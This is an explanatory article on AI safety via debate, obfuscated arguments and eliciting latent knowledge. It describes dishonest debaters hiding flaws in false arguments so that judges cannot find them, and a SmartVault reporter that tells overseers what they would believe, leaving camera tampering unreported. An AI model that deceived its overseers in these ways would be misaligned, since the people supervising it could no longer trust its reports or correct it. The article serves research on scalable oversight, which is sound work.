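# The argument that obfuscated arguments reduce debate to eliciting latent knowledge

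## Debate and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, whose verdict determines each system's reward. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of training a model to report what it knows on questions where people cannot check the answer. Both belong to research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to inspect. Researchers disagree about how the two relate, particularly about whether debate can work before someone solves ELK.

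### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from the observation that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, such as a robot's backflip. In still harder cases, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out those flaws, but its objections may also be wrong, so they need to be answered too. Irving and colleagues proposed that two systems continue this exchange until a person has enough information to decide.

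In debate, two debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Most analyses assume that an honest debater argues for the answer it believes correct and a dishonest debater argues for one it believes wrong. The rules don't assign these roles, and both debaters may give the same answer.

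In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge would side with Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither debater lists everything that bears on the choice. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost because Bali had already beaten her first answer, Alaska.

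The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. Where it does, they hope that self-play, in which copies of one model compete and improve against each other, will settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The debate is used for training, and afterwards a user can ask a question and take the opening answer.

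Irving and colleagues ran one small test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters picked them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Honesty clearly had an advantage here, but the setting favoured it. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can make false statements.

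### Following one branch of an argument

The full argument for an answer is a tree of claims. The main claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to leaves simple enough for the judge to decide directly. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it may even be too large for an AI system to write out, although the system reached the conclusion by a short computation.

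Recursive debate gets round the size of the tree by exploring a single branch. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob names the one he disputes, Alice splits that one, and they go on until they reach a leaf. Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the counting of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. The true number is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob makes her divide the range in half again and again:

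| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check that Alice's halves add up at each step and that 15 is not prime. The true counts of two halves always add up to the true count of the whole, so if Alice's total is wrong and her halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. The debate can therefore trace the error down to a single number. This saves the judge more work on larger problems. For the roughly one trillion numbers below 2 to the power of 40, the debate takes 40 halvings.

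Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, even if the judge can do only computations whose length grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks answers directly can settle only the problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

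*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary use. One system writes a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

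In both cases the outcome depends on the debater who picks the branch. Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, and the reviewer has to suspect the right function. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side raised the criticisms that mattered. If Bob cannot tell where the mistake is, he may well lead the judge to a true leaf, and the judge will then accept Alice's false total. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can locate.

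### What debate is meant to achieve

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described their tests of debate with human debaters and judges, and stated what the debate mechanism should accomplish. If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a problem, the mechanism should favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation by the model.

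This standard depends on what the model can work out, so debate is not expected to answer questions that neither the model nor the judge can. Barnes gave Filan the example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are, which debate would not prevent. Debate is meant for cases where the model has relevant knowledge that people lack. Barnes and Christiano describe a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, and they want it to tell its supervisors what those consequences are. This is difficult because, when supervisors don't know the true answer, most reward schemes favor whatever sounds plausible to them.

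Stated this way, the purpose of debate is already close to that of ELK. Barnes told Filan that one could take a language model that already knows a great deal about the world and use debate as the training signal "that gets it to tell you what it knows". She also said that debate is bad at extracting rules of thumb that happened to work across the training data, because a judge could confirm such a rule only by going back through all those data. Debate is better suited to knowledge that the model could lay out step by step.

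### The SmartVault

The standard statement of ELK is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center. It opens with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and moving machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system runs it.

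That system is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, and one of these may replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. People who see only the video will approve such a sequence.

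Yet the predictor got the video right. To predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft, it had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They do not formally define knowledge but work with clear cases, in which the question concerns something definite in the world, the model understands how people use the words, and some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions by doing so.

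More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A more capable system could find plans that defeat those too, and the owners would have to keep adding defenses. They would rather ask the model, so they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer were "no", the owners could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

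### Two reporters with the same training score

To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. They could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is crude and obvious. They could then label those scenes and reward the reporter for matching the labels. They hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

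The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator instead works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

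The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, and earn the same score, on every scene that people can label correctly. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. In those scenes the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training cannot favor the true answer there, because nobody has correct labels for those scenes. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which copies them and so scores higher than a reporter that answers truthfully.

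Christiano and colleagues then looked for ways to favour the direct translator using something other than its answers. One proposal was to penalise complexity. They reasoned that the human simulator must contain a whole model of human thinking, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor, imitating a person may be simpler. They found a counterexample to each proposal but did not conclude that the problem was insoluble. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

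Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is giving the answer that the system itself considers most probable. A weather system that wrongly infers sunshine from its instruments and reports it is honest but not truthful. They then prove two results about systems that learn from an evaluator's best guesses. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

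The second result shows that a risk exists but does not estimate its size. It does not rule out methods that select on something besides performance, for instance by examining a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model represent the world with the same variables. This makes the problem easier than the one Christiano and colleagues worry about most, where the model's concepts may not match human ones.

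In the 2021 paper, Christiano and colleagues considered debate as a possible remedy. AI assistants trained by debate could teach people about the vault until those people could label much harder scenes. The researchers judged that this would leave ELK unsolved even if debate worked as intended. Ordinary training might give the predictor knowledge that people, even with all their assistants, could acquire only with far more computation. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human available and still miss the tampering. The argument that debate does not solve ELK does not establish that debate needs a solution to it.

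### Credence, soundness and completeness

A credence is the probability that a system assigns to a claim, which may differ from the probability it states. Suppose a debater's credence in some claim is 98 per cent. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if the judge only picks a winner, an opponent who states 99.99 per cent will win 98 times in 100, so training for wins teaches debaters to overstate their confidence. Scoring rules, which reward debaters based on the probabilities they state, can change that incentive.

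A protocol is sound if it does not reward false conclusions. In the prime-counting game, Alice loses when she claims there are seven primes below 16 if Bob can count them. A protocol is complete if an honest debater can win for every true answer it is meant to cover. If Alice had claimed six, she could have given the true count for every half, and Bob could not have won by choosing any branch. A protocol can have one property without the other. If the judge always ruled against Alice, the protocol would be sound but not complete, because she would lose even with a true count.

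For real AI systems, both properties must hold when the debaters have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) includes this in its definition, which requires the debater arguing for the correct answer to have the larger expected payoff even when it can use only strategies that run within a fixed time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise ask that an honest debater be able to win with effort comparable to its opponent's. In the 2018 setup, Bob could always find the miscounted half because he had unlimited computing power.

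A bounded debater may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the flaw. If the judge must then rely on the debater to report its beliefs truthfully, debate works only once someone has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Debates in which the debaters state probabilities might instead need only a weaker form of honesty, one that training can reward.

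## How an argument can be wrong when nobody can find the error

The standard example of an obfuscated argument concerns prime numbers, as Alice's miscount did, but much larger ones.

### Splitting the range of possible factors

RSA-2048 is a number 2,048 binary digits long, the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime with a test such as Miller-Rabin, which checks for an arithmetical property that every prime has. A number without that property must be composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't reveal which ones. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption system relies on that.

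Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate in which Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself. Bob has run a primality test and knows that she is wrong. To support her claim, Alice picks a number X and makes two subclaims: no prime factor is smaller than X, and none is between X and RSA-2048. She chooses X so that both subclaims look equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the subclaim he picked in the same way, and he has to guess again.

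Alice can split a range with almost no effort and without knowing the factors. Bob's task is much harder. The smaller factor must lie below the square root of RSA-2048, and that square root is about 1,024 binary digits long. If Alice kept halving the range and Bob could always tell which half held the factor, he would find it in about a thousand rounds. So if Bob could reliably answer Alice, he could also factor the number. Lying is far easier here than refuting the lie, which is the opposite of what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

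Cutting the range into more pieces doesn't help Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice divide all the numbers up to the one in question into several intervals and claim that none contains a factor. However finely she divides them, at most two intervals contain one. If the debate ends in any other interval, the judge checks Alice's claim, finds that it is true and sides with her. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Bob as doing no better than random guessing in such a debate.

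Bob can also make his own argument. He reports that a primality test classifies RSA-2048 as composite, and he backs the test with a proof that it never misidentifies a composite. The proof has two parts, a lemma and the claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. Alice can give the same answer he gave her, that she doesn't know which part of the proof is wrong but one of them must be. If the debaters keep expanding both, each argument ends in a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

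Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of an enormous number. The judge would then hold Alice's failure to find an error against her and give little weight to Bob's failure to find a factor. Barnes made the same concession to Filan (2021), who had pointed out that primality is easy to test. She was worried about arguments in general, because errors in some long proofs really would be hard to find, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

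### Spreading one error over many leaves

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a proposition A that both debaters think is 50 per cent likely to be true, and she claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is true, Alice's error is the implication, and if A is false, the implication holds and her error is A. Exactly one of her two subclaims is false, but nobody knows which because nobody knows whether A is true.

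She then splits both subclaims in the same spirit. To defend A, she picks another 50 per cent proposition, B, and claims "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". To defend "A implies F", she picks C and claims "C implies (A implies F)" and "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)". Her argument now has four leaves, and the false one depends on the truth of A, B and C:

| Truth of A | Truth of B or C | The only false leaf |
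|---|---|---|
| A is false | B is true | B implies A |
| A is false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Alice defends A with "B implies A" rather than B, because this keeps the number of errors at one. If A is true, "B implies A" is true whatever B is, and so is "(B implies A) implies A". A true claim therefore splits into two true claims, while a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. Alice's argument for a false A has exactly one false leaf, however many times she repeats the step. If the propositions are independent of one another, that leaf is equally likely to be in any position.

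After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 leaves. A recursive debate ends at one of them, so Bob, who can only guess, has about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the error. If the judge instead checks ten leaves at random, the chance of finding the error is about 1 per cent.

The clean checks tell the judge very little. Take a judge who begins with a credence of 50 per cent that the argument is unsound, and who knows that an unsound one would have a single false leaf. A sound argument always passes ten checks, and an unsound one passes them about 99 per cent of the time. The judge's credence that the argument is unsound after ten clean checks is therefore:

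0.5 × 0.990 ÷ (0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5) ≈ 0.498

Ten checks have lowered the judge's estimate of the chance that the argument contains an error from 50 per cent to about 49.8 per cent. To lower it to 5 per cent, the judge would have to check about 970 of the 1,024 leaves.

The logical recipe only shows how an error can spread. Its leaves are longer formulas about the same uncertain propositions, so they are no easier to decide than A was. A real debate has to end in something the judge can check, so Barnes and Christiano describe a looser version for ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the main answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater defends it and repeats the procedure, until they are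 either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

Counting problems allow a similar trick. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. The debaters know the true total for one long range, and Alice overstates it. She estimates the count for each half of the range, then adds half of the discrepancy to each estimate so that the two figures add up to her false total. Each time the range is halved, the amount she has to misstate also halves, until it is smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates. Suppose she overstates the total by eight and the debate takes ten halvings to reach ranges that Bob can count. If her estimates are good, only about eight of the 1,024 short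 ranges will have a wrong count, and Bob will reach one of those less than 1 per cent of the time.

In all these examples, the conclusion rests on many steps, and a few errors are enough to overturn it. Arguments that can survive some errors are much easier to check. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, but no majority does, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she counts as support. Each paper Bob picks from among those has at least a one in four chance of being an error, so ten picks would catch one about 94 per cent of the time or more. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistaken paper could overturn her majority, and Bob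 would have to check all 50.

### What the judge sees

Bob could simply tell the judge that Alice's argument is obfuscated. The trouble is that a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano compare an obfuscated argument with an honest one that is just as long and in which every step matters:

| | Long true argument | Obfuscated false argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
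| What the defender says | An error is too unlikely to worry about | An error is too unlikely to worry about |
| What the opponent says | There is probably an error, but I can't say where | There is probably an error, but I can't say where |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | The step is correct | The step is almost certainly correct |

The judge can't see what the debaters know, and hears the same statements whether the argument is sound or flawed. The judge could find out which by checking nearly every step, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way for a debate to go wrong here. Expanding the whole debate would expose the flawed argument, but the debaters lack the computing power to do it.

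Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs by which a judge might recognise obfuscation, but honest arguments can show the same signs. An obfuscated argument does not follow the reasoning by which the debater reached its view. An honest debater may also have to depart from its own reasoning, because if it relied on an intuition or a shortcut, it would have to justify that to the judge or make a longer argument without it. Obfuscated arguments also tend to be long and complicated, with many steps that all have to hold, but so do honest arguments about difficult questions.

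A judge who knew that the argument was scrutable, meaning that the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, could rule against an opponent who failed to find any. This knowledge rescued Bob's primality proof. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a condition to the problem: the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to find a flaw. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know that it is true. Or the debater may know it only from long experience, as an expert has a feel for which proofs would show their mistakes, and have no argument that a lay judge could follow.

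### Debates about physics

Researchers had known for some time that perfect play in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation deliberately. Their evidence came from debates in which people who understood physics, standing in for advanced AI systems, argued before judges who did not.

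The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning and little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Their first debates, in free text, missed this target even when motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant, so the team designed stricter rules that made debaters focus on one claim at a time.

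Barnes ran into an obfuscated argument while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that faster flow means lower pressure (Bernoulli's principle), that higher pressure pushes water further, and that the pressure seemed to be higher in one pipe, so its water should go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong.

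She might still have won with the perpetual motion argument, which is short and persuasive. But Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other instead of deciding one small claim.

For the 2020 debates, the team also chose its judges more selectively. Workers hired through an online platform had judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. To pass the new screening test, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

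Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples as argument trees, including trees for the iceberg question, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions beneath it are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every node, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. One reader noticed that, in the ball example, the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over the steps, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

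The trees for true answers were no tidier. One already had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The debaters in these trees stated probabilities, and at the leaf where they disagreed most, one said almost 100 per cent and the other said 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Another honest tree had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch followed down to a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of its nodes and had to reorganise that part of the argument.

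This evidence is suggestive but thin. When a reader asked whether other experts had been shown the arguments to see if they could find the flaws, the team replied that it had not done this systematically and would welcome such experiments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce such arguments. They had written a number of them and concluded that a practised debater could probably do so at will. She also thought that familiarity with a subject would help someone notice a suspicious argument. In mechanics, she might sense that an argument looked odd because energy usually gives a simpler route to the answer, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looked like.

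Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this work as a sign that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and that training could well push debaters towards it. It did emerge naturally in the debate about the pipes, where Barnes came upon the problem during play. The 2020 trees are weaker support, because the people who built them were looking for obfuscated arguments and also judged how hard the flaws were to find. A fresh expert might have spotted some of the errors. But an AI system that trains on millions of debates could become much better at hiding errors than a few researchers working by hand.

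### What limited computing power costs

The 2018 theorem covered the problems in PSPACE. By 2020, Barnes and colleagues had extended the result with a rule they called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy cannot adjust its answer to suit the rest of the debate because it has no access to it. With this rule, debate can in theory settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in an exponential number of steps. That number may double with each digit added to the question, and the solution may be far too long for anyone to write out.

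This raised the hope that debate could confirm any answer supported by an argument whose steps a person could each understand, even if no one could read the whole argument. The researchers never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that both theorems assume, but they thought a model might have learned compact ways of representing a problem and could expand only the part the judge needed to see.

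Barnes and Christiano came to regard this as too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters can only do computations of moderate length, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is not trusted, supplies a complete proof of moderate length. Arthur has limited time and checks the proof using random coin flips, with a small chance of error. MA is close to NP, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two are the same. A judge can settle NP questions without any debate, so on this analysis, limiting the debaters' computing power removes nearly all the additional questions that debate was meant to help the judge settle.

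In practice, the debaters would have to write out their arguments in full. A reader of the 2020 report proposed this, with each debater allowed to quote unsupported passages from the other's text. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano note that, with enough computing power to check that many steps, one could skip the debate and give both proofs to a model trained to imitate a human checker. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a large code change, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

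Complexity classes describe debates about physics or code only roughly, but Barnes and Christiano think the same limit caused serious trouble in their experiments. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it in which a layperson could verify every step. The expert's argument is short because it uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and the expert trusts those concepts largely because they have worked before. Without them, the argument becomes long, and it may no longer resemble the expert's own thinking closely enough for the expert to spot a mistake in it. An AI system that used concepts its human judge lacked would be in the same position.

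Barnes and Christiano see two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues later tried to do with a new protocol. Or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data without a step-by-step defense in debate, which brings the problem close to ELK.

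## The argument step by step

Some people already treat obfuscated arguments and ELK as nearly the same problem. Alignment researcher Alex Ray wrote in his short notes, *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*, that he thought ELK was "essentially a failure mode for the approaches to factored cognition" that interested him. Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into pieces a person could handle one at a time, as recursive debate does. A comment about the forum post *elk shaving* describes ELK as "in large part about trying to overcome the limitations of IDA/Debate/etc". IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, trains a model to imitate a person who can pass parts of a question to an earlier version of the model.

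Neither remark explains how one problem leads to the other, and no single text appears to set out the whole argument. Reconstructed from several, it runs:

1. A debater may know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it.
2. The judge sees the same kind of debate when the argument is sound.
3. What separates the two cases is what the debaters believe about the conclusion.
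4. Nobody can check those beliefs from outside.
5. The judge therefore depends on the debaters to report their beliefs truthfully, and training a model to do that is ELK.

Barnes and Christiano supplied the first three steps in 2020. They describe an obfuscated argument as one where "both debaters know the conclusion is flawed" but "neither debater knows where the flaws are". They write that the judge would find the honest and dishonest cases "very hard to distinguish". They did not take the last two steps, and the ELK paper came out a year later.

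### Whether the premises hold

If factoring is as hard as it seems, the debate about RSA-2048 shows that an argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. It doesn't show how often this would happen on the questions that people want debate to settle. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that models come to know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. What a model has learned by generalising may not help it much in finding a mistake in an argument written for laypeople. They believe that "many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small or robust enough" for a judge to verify. If that is wrong, obfuscation may be rare in practice.

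The judge can observe more than the debaters' statements. In the version of debate that Barnes described to Filan, a debater who wants to choose the next branch must give up a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this at every round, reach the mistake and regain what it gave up, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument would lose points without finding a mistake.

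Suppose Bob gets one point for winning and loses 0.01 points for each choice, and the argument takes ten rounds to reach one of 1,024 leaves. If Bob knows where the flaw is, he loses 0.1 points and wins 1. If he knows only that a flaw exists somewhere, he loses 0.1 points for about a 0.001 chance of winning 1, so he does better to stop. He would also stop if the argument were sound and he were lying about there being a flaw. Whether Bob stops can therefore show the judge whether he expects to reach a flaw, but not whether he believes one exists.

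IDA has the same problem. Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in IDA is a way of splitting a question that includes parts the model can't answer. A person can't always tell a split that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer without unpacking the whole tree. So the problem probably doesn't come from the rules of debate in particular. Researchers have failed to solve it, but that doesn't prove that nobody can.

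To avoid being fooled, a judge could refuse to believe any argument long enough to hide a flaw. Debate would stay sound, but an honest debater whose only argument was long would lose. The second premise therefore mainly threatens completeness, and the argument is that ELK is needed for the judge to accept true answers it would otherwise have to reject.

The premise about beliefs also needs a qualification, because the two cases differ in the argument itself, which contains a flaw in only one of them. The debaters' beliefs matter because they are evidence of whether there is a flaw, and using them takes much less work than checking every leaf. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob has this evidence as soon as he runs his primality test. But some arguments also differ in whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw, and that difference might help the judge.

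Friedl and colleagues point out that developers can't see what an AI system believes if people can't interpret it, so they can't base its reward directly on whether a report matches the belief. This premise would fail if researchers learned to read beliefs from a model's internal computation.

Even when a belief is hidden, others can sometimes reward the speaker for reporting it. A weather forecaster's credence in rain is hidden, but her employer can score her forecasts against the next day's weather. The judge in an obfuscated debate has a similar check for the leaves the judge can decide, but not for the main claim.

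The argument therefore depends mostly on its last step, which assumes that the judge needs to hear what the debaters believe about the conclusion and that no available reward would make them say it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the judge asks the debaters to report.

### What a debater could report

Friedl and colleagues turn their definition of honesty, giving the answer that the system itself considers most probable, into a formula. They imagine a system that answers questions about variables, such as whether the sun is shining, and holds its own model of how those variables affect one another. Write Y for the variable in the question and o for everything the system observes. The answer y is honest if

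Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

where the probabilities are the system's own.

The knowledge is "latent" if the person asking can't observe it, even when they have the same data as the system they are asking. In one example, a drone sends its operator the raw measurements from a laser scanner. The drone can work out the shape of nearby objects from them, but the operator sees only meaningless points. Similarly, a judge who can read every line of an argument may be unable to observe what the debater knows.

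Suppose the judge asks Bob whether he believes the conclusion. When Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, an honest Bob answers that this is false. The judge wants to know the truth rather than Bob's opinion, but Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, the honest answers of a system are exactly the true ones if it is capable enough and in a position to infer the right answer. Bob's honest answer would therefore settle the debate. Because the judge can't check that answer, obtaining it is the problem ELK is meant to solve.

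Asking for a yes-or-no answer about each subclaim is much less useful. Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false, and Bob has no idea which. His credence in each leaf is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9 per cent, so by the definition above he honestly answers "true" for all 1,024. He also honestly answers that the conclusion is false. This is as reasonable as expecting each ticket in a lottery to lose while knowing that one will win. But a judge who heard only the answers about the leaves would accept Alice's argument.

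The exact credences carry more information. If Bob doubts each leaf by about 0.1 per cent, his doubts add up to one expected error, which is enough to make the argument fail. For a sound argument of the same length, a debater who is 99 per cent sure that every leaf is true has a total doubt of about 0.01, or roughly 0.001 per cent per leaf. To use this difference, the judge must trust a debater to distinguish 99.9 per cent confidence from 99.999 per cent. Checking leaves at random would be far too slow to test this.

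Credences stated one at a time can also mislead. In the factoring debate, Bob gives a 50 per cent chance that there is no factor below X and a 50 per cent chance that there is none above it. A judge who treated these claims as independent would calculate a 25 per cent chance that both are true, although Bob knows the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by having debaters state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are true. Bob would then say 50 per cent for the lower range and, assuming that range is clear, 0 per cent for the upper one. Multiplying these gives the correct answer of zero. But a dishonest Bob could state the same figures even if both claims were true.

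The judge could instead ask whether the debater would have found a flaw if there had been one. If the debater truthfully answers "yes" and then finds no flaw, that is good evidence for the argument, even if the judge has no idea what the debater believes about the conclusion. But this question is about the debater's own abilities, and the definition of Friedl and colleagues covers only questions about the values of variables in the environment. It would cover this question only if the environment included a variable for what the debater would have found.

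The figures below compare the three kinds of report for an honest debater whose short proof has ten steps and who is 99 per cent sure that all ten are right.

| Argument | Credence in the conclusion | Credence in each step | Would have found a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated false argument, 1,024 steps | Near 0 per cent | About 99.9 per cent | No |
| Long true argument, 1,024 steps | About 99 per cent | About 99.999 per cent | No |
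| Short true proof, 10 steps | About 99 per cent | About 99.9 per cent | Yes |

A typical step of the obfuscated argument looks as safe to the debater as a step of the short proof. The judge could accept the short proof after learning that the debater would have found any flaw in it, but would have to reject both long arguments, the obfuscated one and the true one. To accept the true one, the judge would need the debater's credence in the conclusion or very precise credences in all the steps.

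If an honest debater could find any flaw that existed in its argument but can't convince the judge of this, the judge only has to trust the debater's report of that ability, which is much less than ELK requires. Barnes and Christiano also allow for cases where every argument that people could follow is too unwieldy for the model to search for flaws. An honest debater would then report that it lacks the ability, and the judge would again have to ask what it believes.

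### What "reduces to" could mean

In computer science, problem A reduces to problem B if a method for solving B would also solve A. In this sense, the claim that debate reduces to ELK means that solving ELK would be enough to repair debate. People who make the claim often mean more than this, either that debate can't work until someone solves ELK or that debate would be pointless afterwards.

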